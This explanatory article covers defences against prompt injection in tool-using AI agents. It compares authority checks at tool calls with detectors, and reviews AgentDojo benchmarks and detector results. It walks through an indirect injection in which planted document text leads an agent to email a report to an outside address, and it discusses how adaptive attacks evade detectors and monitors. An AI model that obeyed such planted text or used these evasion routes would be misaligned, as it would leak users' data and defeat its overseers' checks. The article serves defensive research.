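# Runtime enforcement versus detection as defences against prompt injection in tool-using AI agents

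## What is prompt injection, and at which points can it be stopped?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the text leads the model to pursue the attacker's aim instead of the user's. The term dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the chatbot's own user, trying to get round its restrictions or see its hidden instructions. Since then developers have connected models to email accounts, file stores, web browsers and payment systems, so an attacker who can steer the model can also use these tools. An *agent* is a language model that calls such tools in a loop, reading their results until a task is complete.

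Most defences use either detection or runtime enforcement. Detection systems check whether a piece of content, or the behaviour that follows from it, is an attack, and block or clean whatever looks like one. Runtime enforcement systems check every tool call before it takes effect against what the user or a trusted policy has authorised, regardless of what the model has read.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way. An ordinary program, the harness, combines the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email to an address. If the model returns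 a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer.

To act on a mailbox or a bank account, the model produces a request that other software carries out, and that software could always refuse the request first. The prompt grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, until the conversation becomes too long and the harness compresses it. A sentence that arrived in the third tool result is normally still in the prompt when the model writes its tenth call.

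Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count reading as tool use. Their review of 89 sources, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, defines a tool invocation to include any request by the model that makes an outside system retrieve, change, compute or send something. They point out that a mailbox is both something the agent needs permission to open and a place where strangers can put text.

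### One stream of text

The text in a prompt comes from sources that deserve different degrees of trust. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the developer's instructions and the user's request as trusted and everything that tools return as untrusted. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also count the agent's stored memory and the output of other agents as untrusted. They warn that trusting the user's own input can be a mistake too, since someone may have tricked the user into pasting in hostile text.

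The model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Harnesses label the parts of this sequence. Bolin explains that in Codex, every item carries a role such as "developer" or "user", which indicates how much weight its content should have. But the model has to learn to follow these labels, and nothing enforces them.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which a visitor could type a database command into a web form and the database would run it. Parameterised queries cured this by keeping the visitor's input in a slot that the database engine can never interpret as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no equivalent of that slot. A model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction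 between data and instructions, so prompt injection may never have a complete cure like the one for SQL injection.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that role labels can have little effect on which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical web text in different role labels and trained a small classifier to identify the label from a model's internal activations. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the trace that the label leaves. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. Passages that the model had originally produced as its own private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text. The scores depended on the style of the writing, which an attacker can control. This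 is a single conversation on one open-weight model, though the paper reports similar results across several other models.

### Direct and indirect injection

Direct injection arrives in the user's own turn, while indirect injection arrives in material that the agent reads as it works, such as a web page, an email or a shared file. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection and demonstrated it against real products, including Bing's chatbot. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him, which he can do without access to the recruiter's system.

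Indirect prompt injection is the more serious problem for agents, and nearly all prompt injection research on tool-using agents addresses it. Because the user is the victim in an indirect attack, defenders can treat the user's request as evidence of what the agent should be doing and check its actions against that request. The same check is little use in a direct attack, where the user may be the attacker.

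### The quarterly report

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) contains an example simple enough to serve throughout. A user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. One of the documents that the agent retrieves also contains a request to send a copy to an outside address. In the loop, the attack runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with the developer's instructions and the list of tools.
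2. The model calls the file-search tool. The harness runs the search and appends the result, which includes the report's file identifier.
3. The model calls the tool that opens the file. The text comes back into the prompt, and the attacker's sentence comes with it.
4. The model calls the email tool with Alice's address and the report attached.
5. The model calls the email tool again, with the outside address and the same attachment.
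6. The model tells the user that the report is on its way to Alice.

Step 5 does the harm, but it looks normal on its own because the agent is authorised to use the email tool and has used it correctly. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

The defender also cannot forbid all untrusted text from influencing the agent's actions. The file identifier at step 2 came from a search result, not from the user. That result is as untrusted as the document, but the agent cannot send Alice anything without the identifier. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* distinguishes two kinds of influence. The identifier fills in a detail of a task the user has already authorised, whereas the outside address would widen the authority the user gave.

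### Where a defence can step in

An attack can first be stopped at step 3, after the file is opened and before its text enters the prompt. A detector reads the text and judges whether it contains an attack. If it flags one, it can delete the suspicious sentence, attach a warning or abort the run. Alice still gets her report if the detector deletes the sentence, but she gets nothing if it aborts the run.

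The next place to stop the attack is the model itself. Developers can train it to disregard instructions that appear in tool results, so that step 5 never happens even though the sentence enters the prompt. This training can substantially lower the rate of successful attacks, but it gives the model only a learned tendency to resist them.

The last opportunity to stop the injection comes after the model has proposed step 5 and before the harness runs it. A *monitor*, a component outside the model, compares the proposed call with what the user authorised. It allows the email at step 4 because the user named Alice, but refuses the one at step 5 because nobody with authority named the outside address. The monitor does not need to determine whether the document was hostile, which is the basis of the argument for checking authority.

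Wang and colleagues survey 41 papers on defences and place 18 at the level of text, seven at the level of the model and 16 at the level of execution, where tool calls happen. These levels don't separate detectors from other defences, because a detector can operate at any level. Seven of the 18 text-level papers contain no detector and instead reword or mark up the prompt to keep the model on its task. Three of the seven model-level papers describe detectors, which look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity.

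Some methods that inspect tool calls are still detectors. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent twice at each step, once normally and once with only the tool results and a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. If the second run produces a tool call that closely resembles one in the first, the call apparently did not depend on what the user wanted, and MELON raises an alarm. In the example, the agent has no reason to write to Alice in the second run but may well write to the outside address again, and MELON would detect the attack from that match. Wang and colleagues classify MELON under execution, but by the definitions above it is a detector, because it infers an attack from the agent's behaviour and does not check calls against a list of what the user has permitted.

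A product can also combine the approaches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks in the company's coding agent. One scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. The other examines riskier actions before they run and decides whether the user authorised them. Anthropic gives this second check the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the tool results, so that planted text cannot reach it directly. Like runtime enforcement, the second check decides whether an action may run, but it relies on a language model for that decision, so it makes errors of judgement as a detector does.

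### Measuring a defence

Researchers judge these methods mainly by two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes. A third quantity, *over-blocking*, is the amount of legitimate work that a defence refuses or breaks.

The figures below are invented. An agent attempts ten tasks with no attack, first without a defence and then with one. It then repeats both rounds with an instruction planted in something it reads.

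| Task | Completed, no defence | Completed, with defence | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the quarterly report to Alice | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Summarise unread email | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pay the invoice in the inbox | yes | refused | yes | no |
| Book the cheapest hotel near a venue | no | no | no | no |
| Add a meeting to the calendar | yes | yes | no | no |
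| Answer a customer about an order | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Carry out the steps in a colleague's note | yes | refused | yes | no |
| Translate a contract | yes | yes | no | no |
| Find a supplier's telephone number | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reconcile two spreadsheets | no | no | no | no |

The defence cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 10%, but utility also falls from 80% to 60%. The hotel and spreadsheet tasks do not count against the defence, since the agent could not complete them without it either. The fall in utility comes from over-blocking, which stops the agent from completing the invoice task and the one involving the colleague's note, two of the eight it could otherwise complete. Both depend on instructions or details that the user left to a document, and defences tend to handle such tasks poorly.

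Attack success rate should be read alongside a measure of how much legitimate work the defence allows, because a defence that refused every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero. The unit of counting also matters. Anthropic reports the share of harmless actions that its check blocks, while most academic papers report completed tasks. If a monitor wrongly refused 1% of calls, independently each time, an agent making fifty calls per task would have at least one call wrongly refused in about 40% of its tasks.

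### AgentDojo

Most of the published figures come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces with working tools: an office suite (email, calendar and files), a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 cases: 240 in the office suite, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking.

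Ordinary code decides each outcome by checking the simulated workplace afterwards, for instance to see whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report utility without attacks and utility under attack, which requires the agent to finish the user's task and do nothing for the attacker.

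An attack can also fail because the agent is not capable enough to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. A low attack success rate on a weak model is therefore poor evidence for a defence, unless attacks succeed noticeably more often on the same model without it.

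The *AgentDojo* benchmark has changed since 2024, and papers do not all use the same version. The edition maintained by the UK's AI Security Institute has 14 attacker goals in the office suite, where the original had six. Staff at NIST, the American standards agency, fixed bugs and added goals such as running a program from an untrusted address. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations, while the experiments in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* used 92 user tasks and 882 cases for each wording of the attack. Small differences between the percentages in different papers may be due only to these differences in the benchmark.

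Some of the cases are themselves flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that the planted text sometimes overwrites information the user's task requires. In the bill-paying task it replaces the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack has nothing to pay, and the measured utility under attack understates the defence's performance. Most of the tasks also require the agent to work out little from what it reads, which *AgentDyn* (2026), a later benchmark on the same pattern, was designed to address.

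The attacks that come with AgentDojo are *static*, meaning they were written without regard to the defence being tested. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence and tailors the attack to it. Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others could add adaptive attacks, and warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a particular fixed attack but little else. Many later papers still report only results against static attacks.

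## Why check authority at the tool call instead of looking for malicious text?

An attacker who adapts to a detector can keep rewording the planted text until the detector misses it. The case for runtime enforcement is that a monitor can base its decisions on things the attacker has no way to reword. The argument runs as follows:

1. The harm is an action, so it has to pass through a tool call.
2. Whether a piece of text is malicious depends on its wording and context, and the attacker controls the wording and much of the context.
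3. Whether the agent has authority for an action depends on the user's request and the policy, and the attacker controls neither.
4. A check on authority can therefore hold even when the attacker has deceived the model.

Narisetty and colleagues put it more briefly: in an agent with tools, prompt injection is "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

### How far each premise holds

In the quarterly-report example, the harm occurs when the harness sends the second email, not when the model reads the planted sentence or proposes the email. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* accordingly counts an attack as failed if the agent only reads or discusses the planted text, or proposes a call that the monitor then refuses.

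This definition leaves out some harms, because planted text can also distort what the agent tells the user. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitor of that name, includes a test attack that aims only to make the agent present a ranking of suppliers drawn from unreliable documents. The agent can do that by reading files and writing an answer, so there is no unauthorised payment or email for a monitor to block. The argument for checking tool calls therefore offers little to someone worried mainly about misleading answers.

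The wording of a request may not show whether it is malicious. "Please send a copy to our auditors at this address" could come from a colleague or an attacker. Qin and colleagues contrast this with jailbreaking, where a user tries to get a model to produce content it should refuse, such as instructions for something dangerous. That content is recognisable, whereas an attack on an agent may consist entirely of routine steps, such as reading a file and sending a message, which the attacker can present as compliance work or debugging. If the detector is itself a language model, the attacker can also try to manipulate it through the text it reads. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences that worked on the text or the model.

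Permission to email Alice, by contrast, comes from a sentence the user typed before the agent opened any document. Nothing the attacker writes in the report can change that sentence. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* assumes that the attacker may control what tools return but cannot alter the user's request, the tool definitions, the monitor or the program that executes the calls. This assumption is reasonable for indirect injection, unless the user has pasted in hostile text.

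If this is right, an attacker who fully controls the model's reasoning can still only make it *propose* calls. But the monitor can let harm through if the policy is too loose, or if the attacker finds a harmful action that the user's permission covers. For example, planted text might lead the agent to attach the wrong file to the email for Alice, and a monitor that checked only the recipient would allow it.

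### Influencing an action and authorising it

Both papers state the central distinction formally. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, c is a tool call that the model has proposed and O is an observation, meaning anything a tool has returned. Then:

Induced(c, O) ⇏ Permitted(c)

The fact that an observation led the model to propose a call does not imply that the call is permitted. Permission depends on the user's request and on the legitimate steps taken so far. A violation occurs when a call runs without it:

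Violation(c) = Execute(c) and not Permitted(c)

Qin and colleagues describe an action a by its type, its target and its expected effect. They distinguish an action that the content *suggested* from one that the task and policy *justify*:

Suggested(a) ⇏ Justified(a)

Execute(a) ⇒ Justified(a)

The last line is the rule the monitor has to maintain. It is logically the same as requiring that no violation ever occurs, although Qin and colleagues let an organisation's policy, as well as the user, grant authority. Neither version contains a term for malice, so it is also a violation if the agent misreads an innocent document and tries to email a stranger, and a monitor should stop it for the same reason.

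The rule still lets content fill in the details of an authorised task, as the file identifier does in the quarterly-report example. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls this kind of influence *runtime instantiation* and distinguishes it from *authority expansion*, which covers new operations, new recipients, wider permissions and any external effect the user did not authorise. The same string can have either kind of influence. An email address in a contact list is ordinary data, but a request to forward the report to that address is an attempt to expand the task.

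Suppose an agent finds an outside address in a document, saves it to the user's contacts, and looks it up two steps later. The address now comes from the user's own contact list, but it has no more authority than it had in the document. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* therefore requires a monitor to track where a proposed action or argument originated, however many harmless steps come in between.

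Qin and colleagues similarly distinguish evidence from authority. An attacker's document can describe an outside server as an "audit" endpoint, and the address can be valid and correctly copied, but none of this authorises the agent to send reports there. In their scheme, each grant of authority records who issued it, what it covers and when it expires, and the issuer can never be a web page or tool result. Authority for a single step may be narrower than authority for the whole task, but never wider.

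Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two separate graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A monitor checks both when the agent makes a tool call. The outside address appears in the second graph because it came from a document, but no path in the first graph leads from the user to that recipient.

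Some requests fall between the two kinds of influence. If the user asks the agent to send the report to "the project lead" and only a document names that person, the recipient comes from untrusted content but fills a gap the user left. Whether this counts as filling in a detail depends on which documents the user would accept as a source for the name, and the formulas do not determine that.

### The confused deputy

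The idea of separating a request from the authority behind it is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named the problem of failing to separate them, using what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

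Hardy considers several ways to make the compiler check file names. It could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Banning writes to the compiler's directory would block people who were entitled to write there. Banning writes only to the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to add each new one to the ban. Lists of suspicious phrases in documents have the same weakness, because they miss any phrase that nobody has added.

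In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, and no way to specify which authority to use for a given write. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer could pass the compiler a capability for his own output file but not for the billing file, because he did not have one for that file.

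In the quarterly-report attack, the email tool combines the user's permission to use the mailbox with a recipient chosen by the attacker. Under a capability scheme, the user's request would give the agent a reference to Alice that included permission to write to her, while the outside address would be only text, carrying no permission. The comparison with Hardy's compiler is limited, because programmers knew which line of code served whom and could rewrite the compiler to present the right capability for each write. Nobody can reliably get a language model to report whose wishes it is acting on, so a component outside the model has to keep track.

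### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described what such a component would have to be like. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program he chose. Anderson's answer was to limit every program to the data and programs that an outside authority had approved for the user on whose behalf it ran. A *reference monitor* would check each attempt at access, whatever the program's purpose. Its implementation had to meet three requirements:

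- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

For an agent, the first requirement means that nothing in a document can change the policy. The second means that every route to a tool passes through the monitor. The second requirement is hard to meet because some agent frameworks execute generated code where the monitor cannot observe it, or produce side effects inside a tool server, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. A single call that runs a script may perform a hundred actions. Anderson adds that if designers exempt some programs from checking, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements.

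The size requirement is a reason not to use a language model as the monitor. Anderson ruled out a commercial operating system for this role because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and a language model has billions of parameters. Comparing a recipient with a list takes only a few lines of code. Narisetty and colleagues therefore prefer a small, deterministic policy engine to a model acting as judge, and note that using a language model to write the policy also makes the system harder to verify.

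Anderson was sceptical of security testing by "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into a system. They could reveal a flaw by breaking in, but if they failed, it showed only that they had not found a way in. Similarly, a defence that stops every attack in AgentDojo may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### Permission as the default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned this kind of experience into eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of them appear throughout the literature on agents. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. *Least privilege* requires every program to run with only the permissions its job needs. For the quarterly report, those would be permissions to search the files, open the report and send one email to Alice.

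Complete mediation is awkward for agents in two ways. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, but every tool call comes from the model, and the system cannot tell from the call alone whether the user's words or the attacker's led to it. Second, Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to treat remembered decisions with suspicion. If a user approves the email to Alice by clicking "always allow email", the stored approval will also cover email to the outside address.

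A third principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is the closest to the choice between enforcement and detection. It says to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder prefer permission because its mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a permission-based system tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in an exclusion-based system tends to allow something it should have refused, which may go unnoticed in normal use. For example, a user will complain if a monitor blocks an email because of a gap in its permission list, but if a gap in a detector's training lets the report leave the company, the user just gets a message confirming that Alice has her copy.

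A check that errs towards refusal is safer, but it blocks some legitimate work. Saltzer and Schroeder also include ease of use among their principles, because people make mistakes when protection does not match how they think about their goals. They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### Integrity levels

Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model assigns integrity levels to programs and data, and governs what a program may do after it has read something untrustworthy. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, a program may read data below its own level, but its level then drops to match. It may never write to anything above its current level.

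An agent that opens an outside document therefore drops to the document's integrity level and can no longer authorise a sensitive action such as sending company files. If the rule covers the whole agent, it blocks both the email to Alice and the one to the attacker, because the agent has already read untrusted search results. Narisetty and colleagues allow the level to be raised again only through endorsement from a trusted channel. The user's instruction to send the report to Alice can endorse that email, but nothing endorses the one to the attacker. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks and worked out how that property relates to this kind of integrity.

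### What the comparison with SQL injection supports

Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with other attacks that exploit a channel carrying both commands and data. These include buffer overflows, SQL injection, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser. Developers brought these older attacks under control mainly by changing the structure of the software, which Narisetty and colleagues say worked where detection failed. Developers marked areas of memory as non-executable, separated database queries from their inputs, and encoded web output so that browsers would display it instead of running it.

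Parameterised queries work because SQL has a formal grammar, which lets the database determine which parts are commands before it inserts the visitor's input. Natural language has no such grammar. "Send a copy to the auditors" might be a line in the minutes of a meeting, a request to a human reader or an instruction aimed at the agent, and a parser cannot determine which from the words alone. Developers have also trained the model to follow instructions, and it may follow them wherever they appear.

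Tool calls, however, do have a grammar. The function name and each argument occupy separate fields, so ordinary code can read an email's recipient without interpreting prose. This makes the tool call a natural place to restore the structure that the prompt lacks. Checking tool calls is still a weaker defence than a parameterised query, which guarantees that the visitor's input remains data. A monitor needs rules for which values are acceptable, because a model following injected instructions may have filled in the fields. Some fields, such as the body of an email, also contain free text.

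### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

A monitor that watches a program step by step, and intervenes when the next step would break a policy, can enforce only some policies, even if it works perfectly. Fred Schneider proved this in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). The monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and the step it is about to take, not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider assumes that the monitor halts the program, but treats replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one as essentially equivalent. An agent monitor does something similar when it returns a refusal and lets the agent continue.

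Schneider showed that these monitors can enforce a policy only if it is a *safety property*, one that rules out some identifiable bad event. More precisely, the policy has to satisfy three conditions:

- It judges each run on its own. A program satisfies the policy P exactly when every one of its possible runs σ passes some test P̂(σ).
- If a partial run fails the test, no continuation can make it pass.
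- Every run that fails does so after a finite number of steps.

Access control meets these conditions because the bad event is an attempt at a forbidden operation. A monitor can therefore, in principle, enforce the policy "Never email anyone the user has not approved." To enforce "Alice must eventually receive the report," it would need a deadline, because without one the agent might still send the report later, and there is no definite point at which the policy has been violated.

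Restrictions on information flow fail the first condition. Suppose an agent may read a salary file but must not reveal anything about it, and after reading the file it books a meeting for ten o'clock. The booking reveals something if the agent would have chosen a different time had the salaries been different. Observing the actual run cannot settle this, because the answer depends on runs that never took place. MELON, the detector that runs the agent a second time without the user's request, gathers evidence about an alternative run, so it falls outside the class of monitors that Schneider analysed.

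A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that *is* a safety property. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It allows everything until the program reads a file, then rejects every attempt to send. This policy would stop the attacker from receiving a copy of the quarterly report, but it would also stop Alice from receiving hers.

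A stricter policy is always at least as secure, and the strictest policy forbids every run. To guarantee that no information leaks, a monitor of this type must therefore block some harmless runs. Schneider also shows that several monitors working together enforce all of their policies at once, so a company can add a rule about payments without redesigning its rule about email.

### Does authorisation need interpretation too?

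The example so far is easy for the monitor to check because the user named the recipient. But people also ask agents to "sort out the caterer's invoice" or "reply to anything urgent", without giving an account number or a list of addresses. Someone or something then has to decide what the user meant. If a language model does this, it may be no more reliable than a model that decides whether a document is hostile.

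The developers of these monitors concede much of this. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* offers no formal guarantee, because its monitor relies on judgements about meaning that can err in either direction. In 11 of the 17 attacks that got past AIRGuard in one analysis, the guard did not recognise the decisive step as dangerous, which is how a detector fails. AIRGuard contains something like a detector, since it estimates the risk of sensitive actions partly by checking whether the expected effect resembles known attacks. Qin and colleagues limit the damage from a wrong estimate by letting it only tighten a decision, so it can never cause an unauthorised action to be allowed.

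The best reason is that a monitor can work out the limits of the task from the user's request alone, before the agent has opened anything, whereas a detector has to read the attacker's text. The monitor in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* first converts the request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and operations, the objects and recipients they may involve, and any values the user specified. It may misread the request, but the attacker did not write the request and cannot keep adjusting it to cause a misreading. An adaptive attacker can keep adjusting injected text until a detector misclassifies it.

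The monitor's accidental misinterpretations can still help an attacker. If it treats "share this with the team" as permission to email anyone in the company, an attacker who controls one company account can exploit the error. Comparing a specific call with the contract creates a second difficulty. The call's arguments come from a model that has read the planted text, so if another language model makes the comparison, those arguments may carry some of the attacker's influence to it. Anthropic's check in Claude Code reduces this risk by withholding tool results from the model that judges the action, but that model still has to read the proposed call.

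The argument for checking authority at the tool call therefore depends mainly on the attacker controlling neither the user's request nor the policy. It is strongest when the request or the policy specifies the values that matter, because simple code can then make the comparison and the objection has little force. As requests become more open-ended, the monitor needs more information from elsewhere. If it takes that information from documents the attacker can edit, it loses much of its advantage over a detector. It can instead refuse the action or ask the user, but this leads to lost work or interruptions.

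Some requests leave the choice of action entirely to the content the agent reads, such as telling it to follow whatever instructions a colleague's note contains. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* places this unconditional delegation outside its scope. It still covers cases where the note supplies details but the user's request limits the type of action, its target or its effect, because the monitor can check the call against those limits.

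## How do detectors work, and where do they fail?

A detector examines material that the attacker controls, so its designers have to assume that attacks share some feature the attacker cannot easily remove. This feature might be the wording of the attacks, the presence of instructions where none belong, or the effect of the text on a model that reads it. Detectors differ mainly in which feature they rely on.

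### Small trained classifiers

The cheapest detectors are small language models that developers have trained to label text as an attack or as harmless. Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the security company Protect AI all belong to this group. Their training data mixes ordinary prompts with known attacks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes how such a classifier fits into an agent:

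1. The harness sends each tool result to the classifier before adding it to the prompt.
2. The classifier reads up to a fixed length, often 512 tokens, which is less than a page. PromptGuard splits longer text into segments of that size and uses the highest score.
3. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score passes a threshold, normally 0.5, the harness drops the result or stops the task.

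This design assumes that new attacks will resemble the attacks in the training data and that harmless text will not. Either assumption can fail. The second fails in one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, where a tool returns a two-word confirmation that the user's password has changed, and PIGuard gives it the maximum score of 1.00.

### A language model that looks for instructions

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model with no special training as the detector. This "guardrail" model receives the tool result and is asked whether it contains an injected instruction. If the guardrail finds one, it copies out the passage. Models often change spacing or punctuation when they copy, so a short program searches the original text for the same words in the same order, allowing other characters between them, and deletes the match. The agent then continues with the remaining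 text.

PromptArmor assumes that injected text either reads like an instruction or leads away from what the user wanted, and that a capable model will detect it, even though the same model may follow that text when acting as the agent. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded in 55% of cases against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent, and in none when GPT-4.1 also served as the guardrail. The guardrail missed 0.13% of injected results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. The older GPT-3.5 did much worse as the guardrail, missing 16% and wrongly flagging 11%.

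Those attacks were static. Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor also withstood attacks designed to bypass it. But developers tend to find fewer weaknesses in their own defences than outsiders do, as later tests of other detectors have shown.

### A secret task

DataSentinel, another 2025 detector, tests what a text does to a model rather than examining its wording. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detector tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore any text that follows, then appends the tool result. If the model repeats the key, the detector treats the result as safe. Otherwise it raises an alarm, because something in the text has presumably diverted the model. DataSentinel's developers trained this model against a simulated adaptive attacker to make it more sensitive to injections.

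DataSentinel assumes that any text capable of diverting the agent will also divert the model from its secret task. This assumption often fails, even against attacks not designed to evade the detector. When Shi and colleagues compared DataSentinel with PromptArmor on AgentDojo, DataSentinel wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean results but missed 49% of the injected ones.

### A second run without the user's request

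MELON also tests how the text affects the agent. It runs each step again, replacing the user's request with a neutral one, such as a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if both runs produce the same tool call.

Rewording the planted text helps an attacker evade MELON only if it also changes what the agent does. MELON assumes that planted text will produce the same call whether or not the user's request is present, and that legitimate calls will not appear in the second run. The latter assumption is doubtful when the user has asked the agent to carry out instructions in a document. The second run also adds a model query at each step.

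In the PromptArmor comparison, MELON cut the success rate of static attacks from 55% to 3%. The agent completed 59% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 64% when it had no defence.

### Detectors on the text that agents read

Developers usually choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested whether those scores predict how well fifteen detectors, released between 2023 and 2026, perform inside an agent. The AgentDojo benchmark includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, so Liu ran those calls without any model or attack and collected 339 tool results known to be clean. Liu then planted AgentDojo's attacks, ran the same calls again, and labelled every result that had changed as injected. A second test set came from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a shop and an airline, with attacks planted in product names. A third came from BIPIA,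 an older collection of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

The table gives results for five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal threshold on clean AgentDojo results. The last three show the share of injections caught when the threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean text.

| Detector | Clean results flagged | Tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
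|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and nearly the worst on AgentDojo. The rank correlation between the detectors' results on the two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that flagged many clean results on AgentDojo generally did so on τ-bench too.

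PIGuard's training data explains much of its result. The data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but none with the attacks Liu used for testing. It also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of the ones it had trained on and 56% of the ones it had not, so having seen an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks, had trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu found no attack text from any of the benchmarks in the sources checked.

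The threshold matters as much as the choice of detector. In AgentDojo, PIGuard caught about three-quarters of the injections at its normal threshold but flagged a fifth of the clean results. At a threshold high enough to cut false alarms to 1%, it caught one injection in fifty. A low attack success rate for a detector therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

Even the best detectors had large gaps. One group of BIPIA attacks consists of instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's. Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on such inputs, the best detector Liu tested caught 39% of these attacks, and the rest caught 20% or less.

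### Rare attacks and many false alarms

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but agents read far more clean text than hostile text. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 items and 100 of them contain an injection. A detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean items will raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of items that contain an injection, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean items it wrongly flags, then:

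share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

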